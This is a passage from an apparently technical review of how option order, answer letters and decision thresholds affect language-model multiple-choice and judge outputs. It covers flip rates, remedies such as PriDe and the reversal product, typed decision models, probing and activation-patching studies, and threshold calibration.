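More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. This is partly because every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so a model that is 95 percent accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20 percent of them. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was too low for this limit to matter. The gap between the two most probable letters in the original order also predicted which questions would flip, with a median AUROC of 0.85.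 This fits the conjecture that indecision makes answers depend on placement, but does not prove it.

The skew was only weakly related to accuracy (−0.33). It followed PriDe's estimated letter prior, and the answers that flipped tended towards the letters that the prior favoured. As a check, Ok and colleagues scrambled the prior's letters before dividing by it, and the skew rose instead of falling.

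### Which factor each remedy lowers

The main alternative to PriDe combines option probabilities from different orders instead of estimating a prior. Wei and colleagues multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order and chose the option with the largest product. Ok and colleagues compared this *reversal product* with PriDe on benchmarks with at least four options. The table below gives average proportional changes for flip rate and skew, and percentage points for the other columns.

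| Remedy | Flip rate | Positional skew | Range of accuracy as the correct letter varies | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with one fixed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.7 | | |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The range of accuracy was similar under PriDe and the reversal product, but PriDe barely changed the flip rate: 3.5 percent of questions stopped flipping and 2.7 percent started. If PriDe's assumptions held exactly and each question had its own prior, the corrected answers would agree in every order. The remaining flips might come from the shared prior, from estimation error or from an effect of order on the content probabilities, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Model rankings also changed as often after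 PriDe as before. Which of two models scored higher depended on the rotation for 15.4 percent of pairs under PriDe, compared with 10.6 percent under the reversal product.

The reversal product removes only some letter preferences. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out. A preference for A and D over B and C remains, because an option at either end is still at an end after the reversal. This helps explain why applying PriDe first lowers the skew further.

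The last column of the table shows a drawback of making answers stable. The reversal product raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points. In about nine of ten such cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other. An evaluator who tracked only the flip rate would count all of these cases as improvements.

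### Current models in eight orders

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested current models on 1,700 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, and LEXam, a set of law examinations. Each question had four to 32 options. Each model answered every question with its options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. The six text-generating models, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, all ran at low reasoning effort.

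Accuracy barely moved. Each of the six models varied by between 1.1 and 2.6 points over the eight orders. Reversing the options gave GPT-6.1-sol six more correct answers out of 1,700, a gain of 0.35 points. That small gain hides changes on 170 questions:

- 56 answers went from right to wrong;
- 62 went from wrong to right;
- 52 went from one wrong option to another.

An accuracy score doesn't show how many answers change when options are reordered, because newly wrong answers cancel out newly right ones and switches between wrong options don't affect the score. Across all eight orders, GPT-6.1-sol failed at least once on about 11 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in the original order (135 questions). It did much better on the 487 questions that every model in the comparison got right in the original order, answering 98.4 percent of them correctly in all eight orders, compared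 with 96.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Most of these changes would have appeared without any reordering, because a model that samples its output can change its answer even when the request is identical. To measure this, Song and colleagues sent each question eight times in the original order. GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer every time on only 82.0 percent of questions. Across the six models, reordering raised the share of questions with a changed answer by just 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points compared with repeating the original order.

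Ok and colleagues found the same for GPT-6.1-sol on 535 MMLU questions. Its answers to two requests differed on 1.7 percent of the questions when the options were in the same order, and on 1.6 percent when the order changed. For a smaller model, GPT-6-luna, the figures were 16.8 and 21.0 percent, so order clearly had an effect on top of considerable random variation. The 41 open models had no random variation because the experiment always took their most probable letter, so order alone explains their flips.

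Each option kept its identifier in all eight orders, so a fixed preference for one letter would have favoured the same option every time and could not by itself have changed the answer. But moving an option also changes which options surround it, so the result doesn't cleanly measure position preference. The random orders did not place each option equally often in each position, and the flip-rate identity does not apply to them.

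Repeating a question with its options reordered gave limited help in correcting errors. Taking the most common answer over eight orders raised accuracy by 0.46 points for GPT-6.1-sol and by 5.63 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, whose answers were much less stable. Even when GPT-6.1-sol chose the same option in all eight orders, it was wrong 21.5 percent of the time.

### Models that return probabilities and no text

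Song and colleagues mainly studied *typed decision models*, a new kind of model that returns no text. Such a model receives context, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe released the best-known one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and other developers soon built models with the same interface. These models cannot refuse in prose or embed their choice in a sentence, which removes the parsing failures that distort many benchmark scores. In TypeSafe's own tests, Jev was more than 400 times cheaper than the language models it was compared with.

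A model that chooses an answer without generating text still reads the options as a list. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, but the survey that accompanies Song and colleagues' experiments describes how the public imitations work. The simplest show an ordinary language model the lettered options and apply the softmax function to the logits of those letters alone. This is close to the first-token rule for scoring a chatbot, and the logits already include any preference for a letter or position. The hidden states at each option also can't reflect the options listed after it. Leaving out generation removes the random draw, so a repeated request tends to get the same answer, but the probabilities still depend on the order of the options.

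Some designs encode each option separately, so that its place in the list cannot affect its score. But the score then can't take the other options into account, even though scoring an option like "none of the above" requires it.

The measurements show high repeatability and large order effects. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong at least once in eight requests.

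| Models | Same order each time | Different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve imitations of Jev | 0–1.3% | 23.2–64.2% |
| Jev, two versions | 8.8–9.2% | 27.0–27.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (generates text) | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (generates text) | 42.1% | 48.0% |

One imitation, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, chose the same option all eight times on each of the 1,700 questions when the order was fixed, but lost 23.2 percent of its initially correct answers when the order changed. Losses also occurred on GPQA Diamond, where every question has four options, so long lists are not the only cause. There, the two Jev versions lost 16.4 and 22.1 percent of their initially correct answers under reordering, compared with 4.1 and 7.1 percent under repetition. GPT-6.1-sol lost 3.3 percent under reordering. This does not show that generating text protects a model, because the systems also differ in size,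 training and interface, and two of the six text-generating models lost more correct answers than Jev did.

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the effect of position from that of letter more cleanly. They asked three typed decision models to choose the better of two texts, using 1,500 pairs for each of three tasks. Each pair appeared in four versions: as given, with letters swapped, with positions swapped, and with both swapped, so every text appeared in both positions under both letters. The position effect is a text's average probability when it comes first minus its average when it comes second. The letter effect is its average probability under B minus its average under A. Both effects are in percentage points.

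| Model | Effect | Funnier text | More helpful reply | Better summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | First position | −2.3 | −2.3 | −6.1 |
| Jev | Letter B | +3.9 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Clef Flash | First position | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Clef Flash | Letter B | −8.6 | −4.7 | +8.2 |
| Perplexity Decider | First position | +4.6 | −4.4 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity Decider | Letter B | −1.5 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Jev favoured the second position in every task. Clef Flash had no position preference but had a strong letter preference, which reversed between jokes and summaries. Perplexity Decider's position preference reversed from one task to another. The earlier dispute over whether letters or positions matter more may therefore have no general answer, and a prior estimated on one task can favour the wrong letter or position on another.

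Perplexity Decider changed its choice on at most 0.08 percent of pairs when given the same request again, so repeating requests did not reveal these effects. The typed interface also did not ensure that the choice depended on the question. When Agrawal and Mamidi asked Clef Flash which of two replies was *less* helpful, it picked the reply it had called more helpful on 67.7 percent of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B had similarly given the same word in answer to both "correct?" and "incorrect?".

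## Are judging and answering separate steps inside the model?

When reordering the options changes a model's answer, the model may have assessed the options differently, or it may have assessed them the same way and then output a letter that didn't match its assessment. The second explanation assumes that the model works in two steps, first assessing the options and then converting the assessment into the requested format.

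The assumption that a model first judges and then converts its judgment into an answer has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the assessment can be read from the hidden states before the output can. In the strong version, the model forms the same assessment whatever the answer format, and changing the format affects only how that assessment is converted into an answer. Probes can support the weak version, but testing the strong version takes experiments that alter the hidden states and measure the effect on the answer.

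### The winning option and its letter

Wong and colleagues looked for separate judging and answering steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They gave the models school science questions with four options, one per line, followed by "Answer: (". They then trained probes to identify the winning option from the hidden state at the line break after the last option, and from the hidden states at the tokens of "Answer: (".

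At the line break, the probes identified the winner in the middle layers, so this information was present before the model processed the word "Answer". At the answer tokens, they identified it reliably only in later layers. These results don't yet show what the probes detected. As long as the first option always has the letter A, a probe that outputs "A" may be detecting either the winner's place in the list or the letter the model is about to produce.

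To test whether the probes track an option's position or its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the option texts in place and did not retrain the probes. Suppose the options read "(C) white, (A) grey, (D) black, (B) brown", and white is correct. A probe that tracks position outputs A, because the first option was labelled A during training, while a probe that tracks the letter outputs C.

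In the middle layers, the probes at the line break still identified the right position in the list, but they did not identify the new letter at any layer. At the answer tokens, the probes in late layers identified the new letter almost perfectly and no longer identified the position. The winning option is therefore readable before the letter that stands for it, which becomes readable close to the output.

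### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information that plays no part in the answer. *Activation patching* tests for a causal role by copying hidden states from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, where the correct answer is, say, A, and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a changed prompt, where the texts of two options have swapped places and the correct answer is C.
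3. Run the changed prompt again, but replace one hidden state, or part of it, with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards A.

Wong and colleagues express the result as *faithfulness*, where each logit is that of the clean prompt's answer:

faithfulness = (logit after patching − logit on changed prompt) / (logit on clean prompt − logit on changed prompt)

If the logit of A is 6 on the clean prompt, 1 on the changed prompt and 5 after patching, faithfulness is (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit, and 1 means the patch fully restored it to its clean value.

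They first copied only the part of the hidden state that the four-way probes read. At the line break after the last option, this had a negligible effect. Faithfulness rose sharply only at the opening bracket, the last token before the reply, where it exceeded 1. The probes can read the winning position early, but this test does not show that the early signal controls the answer.

Signals at the individual options did affect the answer. Wong and colleagues trained a second kind of probe on the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. They copied this probe's score from the clean run into the changed run, either to the option with the same text or to the option with the same letter. For comparison, they also copied the whole hidden state. The table gives the faithfulness of each patch.

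| What they copied, and where | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, to the same text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe score, to the same letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state, to the same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state, to the same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

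Wong and colleagues take the first two rows as a sign that the score is tied to the letter. A simpler reading is that the score marks an option as correct. The option with the correct text already has a high score, so copying another high score there should change little. Copying the score to the option with the same letter would mark a different option as correct, and the output did move towards that option's letter, strongly in Llama and less so in Qwen.

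In the third row, the clean and changed prompts differed only in their letters, yet copying the whole state to the same text still restored most or all of the original letter's logit. Since the text was identical, the copied state apparently carried the letter with it. Both models may therefore store an option's letter with its content as soon as they process the option, and retrieve the chosen option's letter only at the end. If so, part of symbol binding happens early, even though the output letter becomes readable late.

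These results come from two small models and one prompt layout. One kind of patch edits a single direction and the other edits a subspace with several dimensions, so a weak effect may mean only that the patch was too narrow.

### How attention heads retrieve the letter

Earlier studies examined this retrieval at the last token of the prompt. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, on six MMLU topics that it handled well. They identified two groups of attention heads that work in sequence. "Content gatherers" attend from the last token to the text of the correct option and bring information about it back to that token. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit.

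This sequence fits the patching results of Wong and colleagues. If the last token gets its information from the individual options, editing the states at those options should change the answer, but editing a summary of the winning option at the final line break would not necessarily change it.

The heads are part of a larger mechanism. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward block adds directly to the correct letter's logit, relative to the other three letters. Together, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks supplied 80 percent of the total positive contribution, and patching all 45 at once recovered most of the model's performance. Some of these heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option was correct. They could contribute to the letter preferences seen in benchmark scores, though the study did not test this.

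The correct letter heads seemed to represent a letter partly as "the nth item in a list" and partly as a specific letter. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the signals these heads use to find the right letter into three dimensions without losing performance on questions labelled A to D. When the labels were random capital letters, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. When the labels were 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly even without any intervention. So the retrieval step depends on the labels as well as the position of the winning option.

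Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested which layers of the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct encode an answer's position and which encode its label. They moved the correct text to a different position and patched the hidden state at the last token. The patch switched the answer at layer 24, and a single attention head accounted for the effect. When they kept the position and changed the labels from letters to digits, the switch came at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's position in the list and layer 29 encodes the symbol to output.

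Unusual labels made this second stage visible. Wiegreffe and colleagues multiplied intermediate hidden states by the model's output matrix to see how much probability each layer gave to each token. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not labels in the prompt. The model switched to the right letters at layer 29. Qwen2.5-1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23 of 28.

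Models can also be able to identify the right answer but not give its letter. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26 percent on MMLU by letter, about the level of guessing, but 32 percent when scored by the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68 percent by letter and 65 percent by text. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the ability to give the right letter using questions that state their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested could name the colour, but some could not reliably give its letter. During the training of Olmo 7B, accuracy on the lettered version rose from near chance to nearly 100 percent between 80,000 and 100,000 steps. Some checkpoints that answered these questions accurately still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

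Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only between prompts that the model answered correctly, and Lieberum and colleagues chose topics on which Chinchilla did well, so their findings describe only how the conversion works when it succeeds. When the model gives the wrong letter, the same heads may have failed, or they may have correctly retrieved the letter of an option that the model wrongly preferred. Lieberum and colleagues also warn that later components can compensate for a patch, which hides the role of the component under test.

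### Whether the instruction changes how the model processes the item

If assessment and conversion are separate, the instruction might mainly affect the conversion. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models gave yes/no judgements on five tasks of 5,000 items each, covering grammar, stereotypes, coherence, everyday knowledge and what characters in a story believe.

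The team used three kinds of prompt. One put the instruction before the item, one put it after, and one gave four solved examples with no instruction. They trained probes to predict the correct judgement from hidden states averaged over either the item's tokens or the output tokens. Across the three prompts, probe accuracy varied by up to ±0.7 percentage points at the item's tokens and up to ±2.2 points at the output tokens.

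When the instruction comes after the item, the item's hidden states cannot reflect the instruction. Probes still found about as much information in those states as when the instruction came first. The models evidently encode much of what they need for the judgement before the instruction appears.

Information at the output tokens also had a higher rank correlation with the accuracy of the stated answers (0.62) than information at the item's tokens (−0.15). Part of this relationship may be trivial, since the output tokens include the answer word. The probes at these tokens agreed with the stated answers most often in the earliest layers, where a hidden state still largely reflects the identity of its own token.

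Waldis and colleagues then intervened on attention. In one test they stopped the item's tokens from attending to the instruction. In the other they stopped every token after the instruction from doing so. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Tokens cut off from the instruction | Accuracy of stated answers | Probe accuracy at item tokens | Probe accuracy at output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
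| Item only | −4.0 | −0.8 | not reported as an average |
| Item and output | −58.0 | −0.8 | −3.0 |

The first row supports the claim that the models can encode the item without the instruction. The 58-point drop is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from about 66 percent to roughly 8 percent, whereas random Yes/No answers would score around 50, so most of the outputs were probably not usable Yes/No answers. A model that cannot attend to "Answer only with yes or no" loses both the question and the required format, and Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate these losses.

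Changing what the answers mean gives a cleaner comparison. When "no" had to stand for a positive judgement and "yes" for a negative one, accuracy dropped by as much as 20.9 points. Requiring "apple" and "banana" as answers also affected behaviour. Yet these changes had only a minor effect on probe accuracy at either the item's tokens or the output tokens. Information about the correct judgement was still present, but the models used it less reliably to choose the word. By contrast, asking an unrelated question, how many times the letter "a" appeared in the item, lowered probe accuracy by 10 points at the output tokens and 2 points at the item's tokens.

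The separation varies with the task. When the models could not use the instruction while processing the item, accuracy fell by 13 points on grammar but rose by 6 points on the questions about characters' beliefs. For grammar, the models therefore benefit from having the instruction available while they process the sentence. The averages cover all the tokens of an item, so they could miss changes confined to a few words, and linear probes could miss changes in how the model encodes the information.

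Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, fits the same pattern. It raised the information at the output tokens but left it almost unchanged at the item's tokens. Larger models had more information at both places, with a bigger increase at the output. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the measured information grew by 46 percent at the output tokens and 30 percent at the item's tokens.

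### Tracing a shared evaluator in LLM judges

The most direct test of the strong version is to check whether the same components assess an item under two answer formats. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared ratings from 1 to 5 with labels such as Yes and No. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

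The study used five models and five tasks: grammar (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), similarity of meaning (STS-B), the helpfulness of a response (RewardBench) and the positivity of a review (Yelp). For each task, the team looked for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the output. Patching every connection separately would take too long, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidates on the grammar task alone. *Edge attribution patching* estimates all the effects together:

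1. Pair two items of equal length and opposite quality, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and ask the model to rate each.
2. Compute the expected rating, which is each possible rating multiplied by its probability, summed over the ratings.
3. Record what every attention head and feed-forward block outputs in the two runs.
4. Calculate the gradient at each component that receives a signal. The gradient gives the rate at which the expected rating would change if the component's input changed slightly.
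5. Score each connection by combining the difference in the sender's output with the receiver's gradient, then keep the connections with the largest scores.

In its basic form, the score is

effect of a connection ≈ (sender's output on good item − sender's output on poor item) · gradient at receiver

Suppose a sender has two output values, the difference is (0.5, −0.2), and the gradient is (2, 1). The estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 rating points. For connections between different token positions, the method also multiplies by the strength of attention between them.

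These are approximations, so Feldhus and colleagues checked them by restoring the highest-scoring connections in a run on the poor item. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating. Restoring random connections recovered almost none of it.

They then traced a second circuit for the Yes/No version of each task. They call the part shared by both circuits the *Latent Evaluator* and the format-specific parts the *Task Formatters*. On the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the Yes/No circuit.

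Any two overlapping circuits can be divided in this way, so the division alone does not show that the shared part does the judging. It might instead perform some general function that every task needs. Feldhus and colleagues therefore set the outputs of the shared components to zero and tested the models on factual questions. As a control, they zeroed equally large random sets of other components, in three trials per model. Accuracy on MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, in percent, was:

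| Model | Intact | Without the shared evaluator | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 18 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79 | 82 | 80 |

In four models, removing the shared evaluator did no more damage than removing random components, and in three it did much less. Even where it did less damage, the loss could be large, such as the 30 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-3-27B's performance barely changed after either removal, so its results provide little evidence about specialisation.

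When the team disrupted the evaluator's connections one after another, ratings collapsed. Together with the table, this suggests that the shared components matter more for judging than for recalling facts. However, the two tests differed. According to the detailed description of the rating test, the team replaced signals with those from the item of opposite quality, which can push a rating towards the opposite judgement as well as remove the original one.

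Gemma-3-12B is the clear exception. Removing its shared evaluator hurt clinical knowledge far more than removing random components. Zeroing only the three shared attention heads lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points on each of three MMLU subjects, while zeroing three random heads had no effect on clinical knowledge. In this model, the components that serve both formats also support factual knowledge, and Feldhus and colleagues describe the evaluator as *entangled* with other abilities.

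### Carrying a judgement from one format to another

Feldhus and colleagues next tested whether the classification circuit could use a judgement the model had formed while rating an item. They saved the shared evaluator's activations while the model rated a good item highly. They then inserted them into a run where the model was classifying a poor item and would otherwise have given a negative label. If the activations carry the judgement in a form that both formats use, the output should switch to the positive label.

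The table gives the percentage of pairs that switched. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer, and Llama had no result for similarity.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 91.7* | 0.0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 99.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | – | 50.0 | 5.1 | 96.8 |
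| Reviews | 66.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.2 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness | 100.0 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 41.2 | 5.3* |

In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the activations raised the average probability of the positive label on MNLI from 3.4 to 88.0 percent over 324 pairs. The model kept to the vocabulary of the classification task and never output "5", so the activations did not simply impose the rating's output token.

Even these successes could have another explanation. The good and poor items have different texts, so the inserted activations may carry information about the good item's text as well as a finished judgement. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, the shared evaluator on one similarity item included early feed-forward blocks that encode the input. If the same is true of Qwen2.5-7B, its classification circuit might have computed a new judgement from the good item's content.

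Only two of the other four models' 19 results exceed 50 percent. On MNLI, none of the four switched on more than 4.2 percent of pairs. Feldhus and colleagues propose that the Task Formatters are responsible. MNLI has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), and the inserted signal may spread over them without making one the most probable. In Gemma-3-27B, late components did divide their weight much more evenly among the labels on MNLI than on the similarity task, where the model switched on 96.8 percent of pairs.

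The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen2.5-7B had the same three labels and switched for 99.1 percent of pairs, while Qwen2.5-14B switched for only 5.1 percent in the similarity task, which has two labels, Yes and No. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that formatters in larger models accept a narrower range of signals. They also raise the possibility that the evaluator's own activations depend on the format, which would produce the same failures.

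Their main argument against that possibility comes from *steering*, which adds a fixed direction to the hidden activations. They computed the average difference in activations between good and poor items on the grammar task, then added it to the evaluator's activations while it rated MNLI items. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94. In Gemma-3-12B, random directions of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 runs across two pairs of tasks, so the effect depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the activations.

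This shows that a direction can carry over from one task to another when both use ratings, but it did not carry over between formats. Feldhus and colleagues applied a direction from the Yes/No version of the similarity task to the rating version. The average rating went from 2.94 to 3.01 in Qwen2.5-14B and stayed at about 3.7 in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the best transfer results, it fell from 2.86 to 2.08. They attribute the failure to the formatters, but it could just as well have happened because the model represents the judgement differently under each format.

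Inserting whole activation patterns from a classification prompt into a rating prompt also gave mixed results. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations of model and task. But in all but two combinations, the most probable rating reached 4 or 5 for fewer than 7 percent of pairs. Gemma-3-27B's expected rating changed by at most 0.02 on any task.

### How much of the two-step account survives

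Multiple-choice experiments support the weak version well. Probes can decode which option the model has chosen before they can decode its letter, and patching shows that the answer's position and its symbol depend on different layers. The evidence from instructions extends this to yes/no judgements, where much of the relevant information is present at the item's tokens whatever the model has to answer.

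Models do not generally have a single evaluator whose output can be moved between formats. Only Qwen2.5-7B comes close, and even there the transfer from ratings to labels works better than the steering test in the other direction. In other models, changing the format might alter the assessment, its conversion into an answer, or both. If a judge rates a response highly and then rejects it, a developer cannot assume that both outputs come from one stable verdict.

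Reading out a verdict, however, only requires a fixed direction in the hidden states that ranks items well under each instruction. This is a weaker requirement than the strong version, because different components can produce the verdict under different formats, and a formatter does not have to accept activations from another prompt. Jang and colleagues' readouts show that the information is available under each of four instructions, but because they were fitted separately to each instruction, they cannot show that the direction stays the same.

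## Can a correct verdict be lost at the decision threshold?

The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 of Villuri and colleagues' logic checks, even though its logit margin (AUROC 0.887) and a probe (0.964) both separated valid from invalid conclusions well. Most of the loss occurred at the threshold that turns the margin into an answer.

### Arguments with one-edit errors

Villuri and colleagues used 600 English arguments that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated with GPT-5 in *The Geometry of Reasoning*. Zhou, Wang and colleagues started with 30 abstract proof structures of 8 to 16 steps and restated each one in 20 topics, such as weather and sports. In their prompt, Villuri and colleagues listed the premises, gave a candidate conclusion and asked, "Does this conclusion follow from the premises by logical deduction?"

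Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a *foil*, an invalid conclusion that differed by a single edit. Of the 600 foils, 527 switched a claim between positive and negative, 46 replaced one entity with another from the premises, and 27 swapped parts of two joined clauses. In one swap, the true conclusion is that the application builds and the module counts as tested, while the foil is that the module builds and the application counts as tested. A language model wrote these foils, so the team made another 503 with fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all", and Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to those too.

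Because each proof structure appears in 20 topics, a random split could put the same structure in both the training and test data. Villuri and colleagues therefore trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. They also chose the probe's layer using only the training structures. Its AUROC was at least 0.90 on every held-out structure. Counting the words that a conclusion shared with its premises gave an AUROC of only 0.759, and probes on the model's first few layers reached at most 0.60, so the probe was using more than surface features of the text.

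### How an offset hides a good ranking

The *threshold offset* measures how far the logit margins, here YES minus NO, lie as a group from zero, where the answer switches:

threshold offset = mean margin / standard deviation of the margins

The invented margins below show the effect of a large offset and of removing it.

| | Valid conclusions | Invalid conclusions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
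| Original margins | 3.7, 3.4, 3.3, 2.7 | 2.9, 2.3, 2.2, 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| After subtracting 2.8 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.5, −0.6, −0.9 | 6 of 8 |

The original margins have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the offset is about 4.7 standard deviations and every answer is YES. Subtracting 2.8 from each margin turns four answers into NO. The AUROC stays at 15/16 because the subtraction does not change the order of the margins. The two remaining errors occur because the ranking places one invalid conclusion above a valid one.

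Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's stated answers carry no information.

| Situation | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of a probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Misalignment | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Equally low | Neither |

Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic task was mostly miscalibration. Its margin was positive on every trial, with an offset of +4.6 standard deviations. There was also some misalignment, since the probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's (95 percent confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096). The average valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the hidden-state direction that sets the margin and 2.28 apart along the probe's direction. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they were 3.74 standard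 deviations apart along both directions.

### Moving the threshold

Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold to the margins from 29 structures and applied it to the remaining structure, which raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The fitted value, 2.93, hardly varied between structures.

No other threshold could have been much more accurate. If the valid and invalid margins are normally distributed with equal variance and means 1.72 standard deviations apart, the best threshold classifies Φ(1.72 / 2), or about 80.5 percent, of them correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

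Setting the threshold at the median margin, which needs no labelled examples, also gave 81.0 percent. This threshold works here because exactly half of the conclusions are valid. If 90 percent were valid, a median cutoff would still reject half of all conclusions, and at least 40 percent of the answers would be wrong.

A fitted threshold is also specific to its prompt. When the team reused it with a different phrasing of the question, accuracy was 77 to 83 percent if the two phrasings had similar offsets and 63 to 75 percent if their offsets differed by about two standard deviations.

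Adding four solved examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting a threshold. On 1,120 trials, the offset fell from +4.64 to +0.01 standard deviations and accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.9 percent, while the AUROC changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. The margins before and after had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples changed the order of some trials but mainly shifted the whole distribution. When the model could reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy reached 90.2 percent. No threshold on the original margins could achieve that accuracy, so the reasoning must have added information.

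Examples in the prompt can also shift the threshold in the wrong direction. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that eight examples dominated by one label could reduce accuracy to zero in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One corrective example placed just before the question restored accuracy to 100 percent, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

### Earlier methods of calibration

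Researchers had been correcting biased answer probabilities for several years before this work. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that reordering four examples in a prompt moved a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in the training data. They noted that these biases typically shift all the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, raising the probability cutoff for "Positive" from 50 to 68 percent gave an accuracy of 94 percent.

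Their method, *contextual calibration*, estimates the shift from an input that should favour no answer:

1. Replace the review with "N/A" and record the label probabilities. In one case, the model gave "Positive" 61.8 percent.
2. Divide each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A".
3. Choose the label with the larger result.

For this prompt, the division is equivalent to raising the cutoff for "Positive" from 50 to 61.8 percent. The correction for letter priors in multiple-choice questions is similar, but it estimates the prior by reordering the options.

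A label can also lose probability to other wordings of the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a person could use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than a wrong option with a more common wording. To compensate, Holtzman and colleagues divide by the answer's probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:":

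score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic phrase)

This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6 to 53.5 percent on HellaSwag, where a model chooses how a passage continues.

When every item has the same two labels, the divisors are also the same, so on a logarithmic scale the correction subtracts a constant from the margin, as a fitted threshold does. If competing words such as "Correct" take more probability from "Yes" on some items than on others, the ranking changes too, and subtracting a constant cannot correct it.

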